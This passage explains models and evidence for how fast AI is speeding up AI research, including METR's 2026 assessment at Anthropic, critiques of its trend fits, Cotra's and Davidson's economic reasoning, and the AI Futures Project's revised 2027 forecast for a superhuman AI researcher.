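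METR's *Notes* (2026) include an alternative model by Thomas Kwa, who led the first time-horizon study. It has only eight parameters and forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Fewer parameters leave less room for overfitting, but the forecast still depends on an assumption about how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

### A loop with an uncertain exponent

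Feedback can bend the curve even if *r* is exactly 1. Economists often write the growth rate of efficiency *A* as

c · R^λ · A^(−β),

where *R* is research effort and *c* a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it all, research effort rises with efficiency itself. If the two are proportional, the growth rate of efficiency becomes proportional to A^(λ − β).

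The result is the first section's equation dy/dt = r·y^p, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Suppose that efficiency is doubling every eight months when AI takes over the research. If λ − β is 0.3, efficiency would become infinite in about three years, and if it is 0.1, in about ten. Real efficiency would reach some limit long before then. If λ − β is −0.1, the growth rate would fall by half in ten years. In the causal model, the choice between exponential, faster and slower growth therefore depends on whether λ − β is zero, positive or negative, which nobody can measure until AI is doing much of the research.

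### METR's estimate at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work at the company, gave the first detailed evidence of how much AI was speeding up research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

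The published number comes from straight lines fitted to Anthropic's version of the ECI, and it varies with the analysis. A forum user, dprkay, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
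| dprkay, a sudden jump and then a steeper line | 1.63 |

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) explains that the jump would be the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of models. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper slope also matches the data well. That combination leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI research assistants, and forecasters should not extrapolate the jump itself.

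nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), accepts the acceleration but doubts its cause. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's showed no such change then, and doubled their pace in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Epoch AI cautions that the 2024 change was itself several changes at once, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's line should now stay straight. If AI research is feeding on itself, the line should steepen again.

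Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also called the figure substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Even if one accepts METR's figures, getting from them to the productivity of researchers takes further equations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the growth of efficiency plus the growth of compute. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total requires efficiency to grow three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as efficiency. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Because research also needs experiments, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which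 research output is the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff report informally.

The estimate depends heavily on the square root, which turns a speed-up of 2.5 into a roughly sixfold increase in labour. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds, the increase would be fourfold, and with one-third it would be sixteenfold. In July, Kwa had applied standard economic assumptions to a different figure, the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day, and concluded that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Both estimates are rough, and each depends on a formula that nobody has tested on research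 in which AI does much of the work.

### What the modellers did next

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response to METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

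They reached the new date by several routes.

| What they extended | How | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | Feedback loop | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgment | Straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed for each ECI point | Straight line in the factor of increase | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Recent trend | Late 2027 |
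| Productivity gains that staff report | Exponential | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months. The shape of the curve isn't the only reason, because the rows track different quantities. But the modellers say an exponential may be too conservative for the last row, and most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation.

The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the most suspicion. To get it, the modellers discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which left the few in which AI speeds up research unusually strongly or early. The date follows if those runs have the right parameters. But if the model omits something, such as a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, the remaining runs reproduce that gain through feedback from AI to research and project it forward. When the modellers also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the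 dates moved later.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that the forecast combines. He considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at it than he had thought and is improving faster, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on a loop with three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson raises his estimate most for the first stage. For the second, a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute rules out the view that experiments were already a strict bottleneck, but they could become one later. He raises his estimate only slightly for the third. He therefore thinks an accelerating loop "still could go either way", although he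 expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

Davidson is unsure whether λ − β is above or below zero, so modelling the causes still leaves a choice between types of curve. It does make the choice easier to test, because a model of the loop predicts how fast research should be going as well as how capable AI should be. An exponential fitted to time horizons makes no prediction about research speed, so METR's report could not have contradicted it. The AI Futures Model did predict research speed, and its prediction was too low. Lifland and colleagues tried changing both the model's parameters and its equations to find out why, but reached no strong conclusion about which were wrong.
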